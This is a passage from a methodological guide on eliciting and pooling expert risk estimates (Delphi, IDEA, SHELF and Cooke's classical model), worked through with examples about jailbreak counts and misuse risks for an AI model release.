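When people give a range they are 90% sure contains the truth, the range typically contains it only about half the time. Several ways of asking the question seem to reduce this overconfidence.

The usual request for three quantiles fixes the probabilities and asks the reviewer for the values. Many people find this unnatural. The four-step question lets them choose a range first and then say how sure they are of it. For the jailbreak question from the ransomware example, it would read:

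1. Realistically, what is the lowest number of jailbreaks the company could confirm in the 90 days after release?
2. Realistically, what is the highest number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number will be between your lowest and highest?

The word "realistically" discourages useless answers such as "between zero and a million". The 50% minimum exists because a lower figure would mean the reviewer thinks the truth is more likely to be outside the range than in it, and people rarely believe that about a range they have just chosen.

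Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-step question in three studies, each with between 21 and 34 health experts or ecologists. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident, but much less than in earlier research. In two of the studies, the four-step question did better than a version that told experts how confident their range should be, though with so few people the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

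Because reviewers choose their own confidence levels, the facilitator has to convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. Hemming and colleagues use a simple formula. If L, B and U are the reviewer's lowest value, best guess and highest value, C is the stated confidence and S is the common level, then:

- new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C
- new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose one reviewer answers 4, 10 and 30 with 60% confidence. To convert this range to 80% confidence, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each limit by 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower limit becomes 10 − 6 × 1.33 = 2, and the upper limit becomes 10 + 20 × 1.33, or about 37. A colleague who answers 5, 10 and 20 with 90% confidence gets a narrower range, from about 6 to 19. Comparing the ranges at the same confidence level shows that the first reviewer is much less certain.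 If a lower limit falls below zero, the facilitator sets it to zero.

The formula is crude. If the first reviewer's uncertainty followed a bell curve, moving from 60% to 80% confidence would widen the range by about half, but the formula widens it by only a third. Hemming and colleagues accept this because the converted ranges are mainly for comparing answers during discussion, and reviewers can correct any that misrepresent their views. Reviewers still choose their own confidence level before the conversion because choosing it appears to be part of what makes people less overconfident.

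The order of the questions probably matters less. In theory, people who start with a best guess will stay too close to it when they choose their limits. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested this with 550 members of the public. Giving the best guess last reduced the average error by 1.5 to 2 percentage points, from about 22, but the effect was not significant in eight of the nine main tests. The order made no difference to calibration. Asking for the limits first does no harm, but it is unlikely to help much.

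The answers to the four-step question do not fully describe a probability distribution. They leave unclear whether the best guess is the median or the most likely value, and how the probability outside the range is split between values below and above it. Cooke's method of scoring reviewers needs fixed quantiles, so a facilitator who plans to use it should ask for those instead and spend more time helping reviewers express them.

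For the chance of a single event, such as an attack that costs its victim more than $10 million, reviewers using IDEA give only the lowest plausible probability, the highest and a best guess. IDEA omits the confidence question because few people can say how sure they are of a probability. Reviewers also tend to focus too much on the case in front of them. Rowe and Wright cite a survey in which 80% of entrepreneurs gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, when as few as 33% of new businesses survived. Asking how often something happens in similar cases can correct this. Before giving the chance that someone will jailbreak a new model within 90 days, a reviewer could estimate how many of the last 20 major models were jailbroken that quickly.

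Practice also helps. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the more demanding version of the app's training modestly reduced their overconfidence and made their forecasts more accurate. The study was exploratory, and security specialists estimating rare events may not benefit as much. But the training takes little of a reviewer's time, and it also gets people used to the format before their answers count.

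### How Delphi works

In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) reported a study of bombing they had run about a decade earlier. They wanted "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

In classical Delphi, the first questionnaire is open-ended. The experts say which issues matter, and the facilitator turns their answers into precise questions. A panel on safeguards could use this round to point out routes to harm that the facilitator has overlooked. Most later users of Delphi skip this round and start with a finished list of questions.

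The experts then answer privately, and the facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers without names. Anonymity lets a junior engineer disagree with the head of security without knowing it, and lets either of them change their mind without embarrassment. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half of the group's answers has to defend or reconsider it.

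Suppose nine reviewers estimate how many jailbreaks the company will confirm in 90 days, and answer 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15, 40 and 60. The median is 9, and the middle half of the answers runs from 6 to 15. The facilitator asks the four people outside that range for their reasons. The reviewer who answered 60 writes that the company has just announced a cash reward for jailbreaks. The reviewer who answered 3 writes that the company took two months to confirm the last report it received. The facilitator shares both reasons with the group without naming who gave them, and everyone answers again. After the last round, she takes the median as the group's answer.

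The facilitator stops when the answers stop changing much, which can happen while people still disagree. If two camps have good reasons for different estimates, further rounds would only pressure them to conform. Rowe and Wright think three rounds are generally enough. In one experiment they cite, answers improved until the fourth round, and in another they improved until the third and then got worse. Extra rounds also cause more people to drop out.

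Dalkey and Helmer presented Delphi as a way to obtain a consensus, but in *Delphi*, Dalkey does not seek unanimity and regards a spread of final answers as normal. Khodyakov (2023) describes the goal as exploring whether a consensus exists. This goal suits decisions about safeguards, because a company that wants to release a model would have strong reason to welcome even an artificial consensus.

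### Whether Delphi makes answers better or just more alike

Answers usually move closer together. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in most of RAND's experiments a wide initial spread narrowed markedly with each round. But the spread would also narrow if people wanted to fit in. Under the rule for outliers, only experts far from the median have to write a justification or move closer, and some busy people will move to avoid the writing.

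*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which RAND itself published, is the best-known attack on the method. Harold Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that the method produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He advised companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until researchers had validated it experimentally, and argued that its forecasts would remain suspect as long as nobody checked the answers against independent facts.

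Rowe and Wright count sixteen studies that compared Delphi with a simple average of independent answers, sometimes taken from the Delphi panel's own first round. Delphi did better in twelve, about equally well in two and worse in two. Against ordinary meetings, it did better in five comparisons and worse in one, and the rest were ties or gave mixed results.

These counts are encouraging, but they don't measure how much more accurate the answers were. Only five of the twelve favourable studies reported statistically significant gains, and two of those may have used the same data. Many experiments also had students answer almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter, which is very different from having specialists forecast something new.

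Another experiment by Rowe and Wright bears more directly on Sackman's complaint. Some people simply answered again, while others first saw either the group's averages or the reasons their colleagues had given. People who saw reasons changed their answers less often, but when they did, they tended to move closer to the truth. Those who saw averages made bigger changes, which didn't tend to improve their accuracy. In two other experiments that Rowe and Wright review, groups that received feedback, mostly averages, did no better than groups that simply answered again, and sometimes did worse.

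So Sackman was largely right about Delphi in its simplest form, in which experts see only an average. Feedback seems to help when it gives experts something to consider, such as each other's reasons. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting reasons from everyone, including those near the median, since people who give the same number can still disagree about the safeguards. For example, two reviewers might both answer 9, one because they expect few attacks and the other because they expect many attacks but slow confirmation.

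### How IDEA works

IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, is a version of Delphi with one discussion between two private rounds of estimates. Australian researchers developed it after their government asked for better advice on biosecurity, and Murray and colleagues use it for their models of cyber risk.

The reviewers begin their investigation by meeting the facilitator, usually in a conference call, to ask about anything unclear in the questions. They then answer privately, and may consult any source and any person except one another. The facilitator's team checks for obvious mistakes, such as a lowest value above the highest or a percentage in the wrong units, and asks the reviewers about them. The team converts the ranges to a common confidence level, usually 80% or 90%, and plots everyone's answers under codenames.

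The reviewers next discuss the results in person, on a call or by email. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks questions such as what could make the true number very high, but does not try to bring the group to agreement. Reviewers use the discussion to check whether they understood the question in the same way, share evidence and test each other's reasoning. Everyone then gives a second private estimate. The team usually combines these by averaging the lower limits, the best guesses and the upper limits separately. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that this way of averaging has done badly in some large comparisons.

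They also recommend withholding background data until after the first round, because people tend to keep their estimates too close to any number they see. This is difficult with AI safeguards, since reviewers can't judge a filter without its test results. A reasonable compromise would be to provide the test results from the start but hold back the company's own estimate of the risk.

On one question from the reef project, discussion removed most of the group's error. The group had to estimate the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, on one reef. All but one person gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, and the remaining answer was so high that it raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. (One participant in the project withdrew an answer of 60 as a mistake and replaced it with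 0.6.) Using the median instead of the average would have removed most of the error without any discussion, because the median was at most 0.50 from the start. But a lone extreme answer would also have little effect on the median if it were right, and the panel can find out whether it is right only by asking about it.

The main test of IDEA was the reef study as a whole. Seventy-six people answered 14 questions about the coming months, on subjects such as water temperature, coral bleaching and fish catches. The researchers assigned them at random to eight groups, and 58 stayed for the second round. The researchers later obtained the true values for 13 of the questions.

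On the study's error scale, where zero is perfect, the typical individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the typical group's average scored 0.032. After discussion, the typical group's score improved to 0.027. The groups' 80% ranges contained 69% of the true values before discussion and 77% after, a difference of one answer out of 13. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall.

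On these figures, averaging improved accuracy more than discussion did. People changed their best guess on only about three of the 13 questions, and the new guess was closer to the truth about two-thirds of the time. When a group's average changed, it improved only 52% of the time. A few large corrections, such as the starfish one, probably produced much of the gain.

The study also had no control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so people may have improved just by thinking again. The same doubt applies to Burgman and colleagues' workshops, although average accuracy improved after discussion in all six. According to Hemming and colleagues' guide, Hanea and others found that adding one discussion to a standard Delphi made answers more accurate in a forecasting tournament for a US intelligence research agency.

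Older experiments give weaker support for discussion. Rowe and Wright review six comparisons of Delphi with the nominal group technique, in which people estimate, talk and estimate again, as in IDEA. The nominal group technique did better in two, Delphi did better in one, and the other three found no notable difference. Perhaps discussion helps when people have misread a question or hold different evidence, and hurts when the most eloquent person is wrong. A panel on safeguards will often have both problems. The facilitator can limit the influence of eloquence by holding the discussion in writing, under codenames.

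For IDEA, Hemming and colleagues allow between two weeks and four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for a panel to answer up to 20 or 30 questions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month after slowing its release, so a company on a similar schedule would need to have its questions and panel ready before the model was finished. Going faster is possible but risky. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) allowed 15 minutes per question in a two-hour workshop, and afterwards had to discard the answers of two experts who had misread what they were estimating.

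### How SHELF works

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the experts meet and agree on a single probability distribution. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the procedure. The facilitator first trains the experts with a practice question. The experts then tell each other about their expertise, their evidence and any interest they have in the result. Each expert privately gives a minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group.

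After discussing the differences, the experts try to agree on one curve. The facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so they can agree without all changing their minds. For example, a reviewer who still thinks a jailbreak is very likely can accept that such an observer would give some weight to her colleagues' arguments. The facilitator then tests the curve by spelling out what it implies, such as a one in ten chance of more than 50 confirmed jailbreaks, and the group adjusts the curve if this seems wrong.

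This makes the experts, rather than a formula, responsible for the final answer, so they are less likely to disown it. Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with equal weights and with Cooke's method while planning a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three methods did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. But this was only one elicitation. The other two methods also combined the experts' individual answers, so SHELF's advantage may have come from the discussion rather than from reaching agreement.

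SHELF also gives up anonymity when the pressure on experts is greatest. In a company that has already announced a release date, a junior reviewer might defer to a vice-president about what an impartial observer would believe. A company that uses SHELF should at least keep the private first-round estimates and show them to the decision-maker alongside the agreed curve.

### When reviewers still disagree

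Suppose seven reviewers estimate the chance that a ransomware gang will use the model in an attack costing its victim more than $10 million within a year. After discussion, four say 2%, three say 30%, and none will change their answer.

| Method | How it handles the disagreement | What the decision-maker receives |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | The facilitator stops when answers are stable and takes the median | 2%, with the middle half of answers running from 2% to 30% |
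| IDEA | The facilitator's team averages the final estimates and reports each one as well | 14%, with the seven individual estimates |
| SHELF | The group agrees what an impartial observer would believe, or splits into camps if it can't | One agreed figure between 2% and 30%, or both figures separately |

No reviewer believes that the chance is 14%, and the 2% figure doesn't reflect the estimates of nearly half the panel. Whichever method the company uses, the decision-maker should see both camps' estimates and the reasons for them. For instance, if the reviewers disagree about whether gangs will bother to jailbreak this model when an unprotected one is available, the company may be able to investigate that before release.

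When answers differ by a factor of a hundred, however, as they did for the starfish, someone has most likely misread the question or used the wrong units. The facilitator should clarify the wording and let everyone answer again. In its Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic instead went back only to the people whose answers were inconvenient.

People are probably conforming if the spread of estimates halves between rounds without anyone offering a new reason or piece of evidence, or if the estimates gather around those of one senior person whose codename everyone has guessed. The facilitator can ask everyone who changed their estimate to write a sentence explaining why, and can give the decision-maker the first-round estimates as well as the final ones. If important new evidence comes up in the discussion and hardly anyone revises their estimate, people may be clinging to their first answers.

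Finally, the facilitator should check who has dropped out. In the reef study, 18 people left after the first round, mostly because they were too busy, and their first answers had been about as accurate as everyone else's. On a safeguards panel, the most worried reviewers might quit because they think the company has already made up its mind. The final average risk estimate would then fall even though nobody had become less worried.

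## Scoring and weighting reviewers with Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give every reviewer's final estimate the same influence, however well or badly that reviewer judges uncertainty. Job titles, experience and the opinions of colleagues are poor guides to who deserves more. Roger Cooke's method, known as the classical model because it borrows its test from classical statistics, has reviewers sit an exam. They answer seed questions, whose true answers the facilitator knows or soon will, in the same format as the target questions. The facilitator then does the following:

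1. She counts where the true answers fall relative to each reviewer's quantiles, and turns the counts into a calibration score.
2. She measures how concentrated each reviewer's answers are, which gives an information score.
3. She multiplies the two scores to get a weight, and sets the weight to zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.
4. For each target question, she takes the weighted average of the reviewers' probability distributions.

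Reviewers agree to this procedure before anyone sees a score.

### Where the true answers fall

A reviewer's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. With the earlier answers of 2, 9 and 40 jailbreaks, the reviewer assigns a 5% chance to 2 or fewer, 45% to 3 to 9, 45% to 10 to 40, and 5% to anything higher. These probabilities, p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), are the same for every question, so the facilitator can combine results from questions about dollars, hours and refusal rates.

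Suppose three hypothetical reviewers, A, B and C, each answer 20 seed questions. A perfectly calibrated reviewer would expect one true answer below her 5% quantile, nine between her 5% quantile and her median, nine between her median and her 95% quantile, and one above her 95% quantile.

| | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | | |
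| Reviewer A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewer B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16.4 | 0.0009 |
| Reviewer C | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.43 |

A's counts are exactly as expected. B's 90% ranges should have contained about 18 of the 20 true answers but contained only 11. C's contained 16, slightly too few.

### The calibration score

The statistic T measures how far a reviewer's counts are from the expected ones. If N is the number of seed questions and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers in the four bins, then

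T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty bin adds nothing. B's shares are 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25, so

T = 40 × [0.20 ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.45) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.45) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.05)] = 40 × 0.411 = 16.4

The facilitator then calculates how often a reviewer whose probabilities were right would get a T at least this large by chance. With enough independent questions, such a reviewer's T follows a chi-square distribution. It has three degrees of freedom here because once three of the four shares are fixed, the last one is too. B's calibration score is the probability of exceeding 16.4 under this distribution, about 0.0009. C's T is 2.8, and a well-calibrated reviewer would do at least that badly 43% of the time.

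The calibration score is a p-value, and people often misread p-values. C's 0.43 does not mean there is a 43% chance that C is well calibrated, nor is it a pass mark. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, which sets out the full algorithm, stresses that the facilitator is measuring how well the data support each expert's probabilities, not testing experts in order to reject them.

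The calibration score penalizes consistently guessing too high or too low, as well as overconfidence. For example, a reviewer might have bin counts of 2, 16, 2 and 0. Her 90% ranges contain 18 of the 20 true answers, exactly as they should. But her medians are too high on 18 of the 20 questions, so her calibration score is only 0.0017.

The calibration score depends heavily on the number of questions. If B had answered only ten, with the same shares, T would have been 8.2 and the calibration score 0.04, because ten answers are weaker evidence of poor calibration than twenty. To compare two panels that answered different numbers of questions, the facilitator uses the smaller number in the formula for both.

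Most studies use about ten seed questions, enough only to distinguish very good reviewers from very bad ones. With ten questions, each outer bin should contain half a true answer, which is impossible, so even the best reviewer cannot score 1. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, calculate that the highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83 and that a score of 1 requires at least 20. They also describe two imaginary experts who give the same answers to ten questions, except that four of one expert's medians are exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the method counts a true answer equal to the median as falling below it.

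Because of such quirks, and because the chi-square approximation is rough with so few questions, Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and ignoring finer differences. They recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions.

### The information score

A reviewer could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, which would give decision-makers little help. The information score measures how much more concentrated a reviewer's distribution is than a flat one, in which every value is equally likely.

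The facilitator first needs a range for the flat distribution to cover. She finds the lowest and highest quantiles that anyone on the panel gave, stretches the interval to include the true answer if she knows it, and usually adds 10% of its width at each end. For a percentage she can simply use 0 to 100. She then draws each reviewer's distribution by spreading the probability of each bin evenly across it. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the whole range that the four bins take up, the information score for one question is

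I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

The reviewer's overall score is the average over all the seed questions.

If a reviewer estimates a percentage and gives 40, 50 and 60 as her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, her bins cover 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 of the range. Her information score is then I = 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.4) + 2 × 0.45 ln(0.45/0.1), or about 1.15. Answers of 30, 50 and 70 would lower the score to 0.55, and answers of 5, 50 and 95 would lower it to zero because they match a uniform distribution.

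The score depends on how the probability is spread within the range, as well as on the range's width. Hanea and Nane point out that answers of 15, 17 and 75 earn about the same score as 40, 50 and 60, though the first range is three times as wide. The first set puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17, which is a very precise claim.

The true answer affects the information score only when it stretches the range, so a reviewer can raise her score simply by giving narrower intervals. The score also depends on the rest of the panel, because one colleague's absurdly high upper limit stretches the range and makes everyone else's answers look more concentrated. Facilitators therefore can't compare information scores between panels. When the answers to a question span more than about four orders of magnitude, facilitators usually do the whole calculation on a logarithmic scale.

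### From scores to weights

Each reviewer's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if their calibration score is below the cut-off. Suppose A's answers are rather vague, C's are fairly precise and B's are the most precise.

| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Reviewer B | 0.0009 | 1.8 | 0.002 | 0 |
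| Reviewer C | 0.43 | 1.1 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

B's calibration is below the cut-off, so A and C share all the weight: 0.40/0.87 = 0.46 and 0.47/0.87 = 0.54.

If the facilitator weighted reviewers by information alone, B would get 55% of the weight. Under the classical model, B would get only 0.2%, even without a cut-off. If B's calibration score stayed the same, B would need an information score of about 430 to match A's product of the two scores. The highest information score among the 322 experts in the older studies that Hanea and Nane examined was 3.81.

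Even narrower ranges would lower B's combined score. Halving every range would raise B's information score from 1.8 to about 2.4. But if just two more true answers then fell outside the ranges, making the counts 5, 5, 4 and 6, B's calibration score would drop from 0.0009 to 0.000014, and the product of the two scores would be 50 times smaller.

This imbalance is deliberate. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Calibration therefore determines which reviewers have any influence, and information mainly divides that influence among reviewers with similar calibration. Reviewers like B are also common. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports that only 140 of 530 experts in 49 studies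 between 2006 and 2019 had calibration scores above 0.05.

The division of weight between A and C is much less secure than B's exclusion. Suppose C had given a slightly higher upper limit on one of the 20 questions, so that one more true answer fell inside the range. C's calibration would have been 0.71 instead of 0.43, and C's weight 0.66 instead of 0.54. Hanea and Nane advise ignoring differences of this size, but the formula still adjusts the weights for them. A facilitator should remove one seed question at a time and check how much the final answer changes.

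### Pooling the answers to a target question

The weights now go to work on a target question, such as how many working hours a team of professional testers will need to find the first jailbreak that meets the facilitator's definition. The reviewers give these answers:

| | 5% | 50% | 95% | Chance of 40 hours or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 10 | 60 | 200 | 32% |
| Reviewer B | 150 | 160 | 175 | 1% |
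| Reviewer C | 20 | 40 | 90 | 50% |
| Pooled, with classical-model weights | 12 | 49 | 186 | 42% |

To pool the answers, the facilitator picks a number of hours, finds the probability each reviewer gives to that number or fewer, and averages these probabilities using the weights. For 40 hours, this is 0.46 × 32% + 0.54 × 50% = 42%. She repeats this for every number of hours to get a complete distribution, then reads off the pooled quantiles.

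With equal weights, the chance of a jailbreak within 40 hours would be 28% and the median would be 84 hours, because B is nearly certain that the testers will need at least 150. The choice of weights considerably changes how strong the safeguards look. Whether 49 hours is a better estimate than 84 depends on whether skill at the seed questions carries over to the target question, which can't be determined from this example.

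A variant called item weights uses each reviewer's information score on the question at hand instead of the average over the seed questions. Reviewers who know little about a question can then reduce their influence on it by giving wide ranges. If C's information score on a question about ransom payments were 0.3, and A's were still 0.4, C's weight on that question would fall from 0.54 to 0.24. Item weights work only if reviewers can tell which questions they know less about. Hanea and Nane found that item weights gave a better combined score than ordinary weights in 41% of 74 studies.

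The formulas apply only to quantities on a continuous scale. They work poorly for small counts, because a reviewer whose median is one jailbreak can only set her 5% quantile at zero. Yes-or-no events, such as whether a government agency will report a $10 million attack, need a different calibration score and many more seed questions. Hanea and Nane say that facilitators should not mix the two types in one exercise, and Excalibur, the usual software for the classical model, doesn't support the version for events. A panel on AI safeguards could often replace an event with a quantity, such as the largest loss that any agency will report.

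### Choosing the cut-off

The facilitator doesn't choose the cut-off by hand. She tries each reviewer's calibration score as a possible cut-off, pools the answers of everyone at or above it, and scores the result on the seed questions as if it came from another reviewer. She keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. For A, B and C, the calculation might look like this, with invented scores for the pooled answers:

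| Cut-off | Reviewers included | Calibration of pooled answers | Information of pooled answers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | A, B and C | 0.97 | 0.599 | 0.583 |
| 0.43 | A and C | 0.97 | 0.600 | 0.584 |
| 1 | A only | 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The best cut-off is 0.43, which excludes B. This changes almost nothing because B's weight was already tiny. The cut-off matters more when it excludes a reviewer with respectable calibration, as often happens. If A and C had made the same mistakes on the same questions, pooling them might have been worse than using A alone, and C would then have received no weight despite a good score.

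Facilitators sometimes worry that giving experts zero weight treats able people as worthless. Hanea and Nane reply that "weight zero does not mean value zero", since a smaller group has often already contributed the same knowledge, and everyone's answers help set the range for each question. In one study of melting ice sheets, two experts received all the weight, but removing a third expert, whose weight was zero, from the panel lowered the calibration of the pooled answers from 0.7 to 0.3.

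The search for a cut-off doesn't always find the best answer. In a defence study with 13 seed questions, three experts tied for the highest possible calibration score, so no cut-off could separate them. Their pooled answers did worse than any of the three alone, and leaving out one particular expert solved the problem.

Cooke rejects having a computer search for the weights that make the pooled answers score best, because those weights generally don't reflect how well each expert did. A reviewer with an excellent record could get almost no weight, and people could try to influence the result by slanting their answers. In the classical model, the facilitator optimises only the cut-off, but she chooses it using the same questions on which she then scores the pooled answers. This makes those answers look better than they are likely to be on new questions.

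### Why honesty pays only in the long run

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get her best expected score only by stating what she really believes. Several well-known rules have this property for a single question, including the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, with lower scores being better. The classical model doesn't use these rules, and Nane and Cooke (2024) use two imaginary weather forecasters to explain why in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*.

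Two forecasters each give a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5 of the 5% days, 15 of the 15% days, and so on. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days at each forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days at each forecast above 50%. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, but her Brier score is 0.18 and the first forecaster's is 0.34, where lower is better. Nane and Cooke conclude that a scoring rule can reward honesty without rewarding quality.

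The example is less one-sided than they suggest. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would choose wrongly on 250 days out of 1,000 with the first forecaster and on only 10 with the second. But an organiser who has to cancel an outdoor concert whenever the chance of rain exceeds 10% would cancel on 400 days because of the second forecaster's predictions of 15% to 45%, although it rains on only 1% of those days. A company that compares a risk estimate with a fixed tolerance likewise needs probabilities it can take literally, which is a good reason to put calibration first.

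Cooke solves this by scoring the whole set of answers together. As the number of seed questions grows, a reviewer can maximise her expected score only by giving quantiles that match her real beliefs. This guarantee requires a cut-off above zero, though the theory doesn't specify its value. Without a cut-off, a reviewer could in principle make up for very poor calibration by giving extremely narrow ranges, because the information score has no upper limit.

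With few seed questions, a reviewer can gain by overstating her confidence. Suppose there are ten seed questions, her beliefs follow a bell curve and are perfectly calibrated, and her information score is 0.5. If she divides the width of every range by 1.2, about 17% of the true answers will fall outside her ranges instead of 10%. Ten questions are rarely enough to detect this, so her calibration score falls by only about 12% on average, while her information score rises by about 30%. The expected product of the two scores rises by roughly 15%. With 500 questions, the same narrowing would usually push her calibration score below 0.001.

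In practice, this loophole is probably a small problem, because a reviewer can benefit from it only if her honest ranges are about right or too wide, and most experts' ranges are already too narrow. The mathematical guarantee also requires that the reviewer regard the seed questions as independent of one another. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, notes that the chi-square curve also assumes independence, and that critics deny that the calibration score is a proper scoring rule at all.

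### Averaging distributions or averaging quantiles

A simpler way to pool answers is to average the reviewers' 5% quantiles, then their medians, then their 95% quantiles. Teams using IDEA usually do something very similar. Averaging quantiles requires no assumptions about the shape of anyone's distribution, but it can give a very different result from the classical model's average of distributions, especially when the reviewers disagree.

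Suppose two reviewers, D and E, estimate what percentage of harmful cyber requests a new jailbreak will get past a model's safeguards. D answers 5, 15 and 25, and E answers 40, 50 and 60, so their ranges do not overlap. The table gives both reviewers equal weight.

| | 5% | 50% | 95% | Chance of 25% to 40% | Chance of more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer D | 5 | 15 | 25 | 1% | 3% |
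| Reviewer E | 40 | 50 | 60 | 2% | 50% |
| Average of distributions | 6 | 35 | 59 | 1% | 27% |
| Average of quantiles | 22.5 | 32.5 | 42.5 | 68% | 4% |

The average of distributions has two humps, one around D's estimate and one around E's, with almost no probability between them. This corresponds to believing that either D or E is probably right. The average of quantiles has a single hump in the middle and puts two-thirds of the probability on values that both reviewers considered very unlikely. If the company had decided to delay release whenever there was more than a 10% chance that the jailbreak would work on most requests, it would delay under the first method and release under the second.

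Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, traces the difference to how each method treats disagreement. When the facilitator averages two distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the variance of the result is

(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4

The second term grows as the experts move apart. The variance of the average of quantiles has no such term and is never larger than the average of the experts' own variances. For example, if E had answered 60, 70 and 80, the average of quantiles would have been 32.5, 42.5 and 52.5. This is as narrow as before, although the experts would have disagreed much more.

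There is still a serious case for averaging quantiles. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that both methods give the same mean (about 33% for D and E) and that the average of quantiles is always sharper (it has a lower variance). A sharper forecast is more useful if it is still calibrated. An average of distributions can be too spread out, as Yu, Taylor and Meng also point out in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*. If D and E are each well calibrated, the average of their distributions will generally be too cautious. And if they differ only because each makes a small error in estimating the same quantity, the truth may well lie between their estimates.

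Whether it is better to average experts' quantiles or their distributions therefore depends on whether the experts' own ranges are wide enough, and usually they are too narrow. In 49 studies from many fields, Cooke found that the average of quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 28 studies, while the equally weighted average of distributions scored that low in only two. Cooke used his own calibration score, but the gap is very large and in the direction one would expect from overconfident experts.

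For a panel on AI safeguards, averaging distributions is the safer default. It also keeps the two humps visible, so the facilitator knows to go back to D and E before passing on a single number.

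## Evidence on whether performance weights beat a simple average

A facilitator who has decided to average distributions still has to choose between Cooke's performance weights and equal weights. In the invented example with reviewers A, B and C, the chance of a jailbreak within 40 working hours was 42% with performance weights and 28% with equal weights. Researchers have compared the two on real panels, mostly using a public database of studies that followed Cooke's method.

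The database began with 45 studies completed by 2006, whose panels had 4 to 77 experts and answered 5 to 55 seed questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) added 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, on subjects including melting ice sheets and obesity. These varied less, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions each, so they are a better guide to what a panel on AI safeguards could expect.

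### How the experts scored

Most experts in the 33 newer studies were badly calibrated. Of the 320 experts, 227 had calibration scores below 0.05, half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. However, 25 of the studies had at least one expert above 0.05, and usually two or more. The best expert's calibration score in each panel was, on geometric average, 890,000 times the worst expert's. If those gaps reflect lasting skill, a facilitator who weights everyone equally discards useful information.

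Performance weights look excellent on the seed questions that produced them. In a comparison with equal weights and averaged quantiles, performance weights had the best combined score (calibration times information) in 26 of the 33 studies, averaged quantiles in four and equal weights in three. Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights alone and found them ahead in 32 of the 33. (The counts don't quite agree, probably because the two comparisons used different versions of the weights.)

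These results prove little, because the facilitator used the same questions to set the weights. If eight reviewers were all perfectly calibrated and equally informative, their calibration scores would still vary by luck, spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. On average, the luckiest would score about 0.89 and the unluckiest about 0.11, so the luckiest would get about eight times as much weight as the unluckiest. The weighted answers would tend to do well on the questions used to set the weights, but the advantage would disappear on new questions.

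### Testing the weights on other questions

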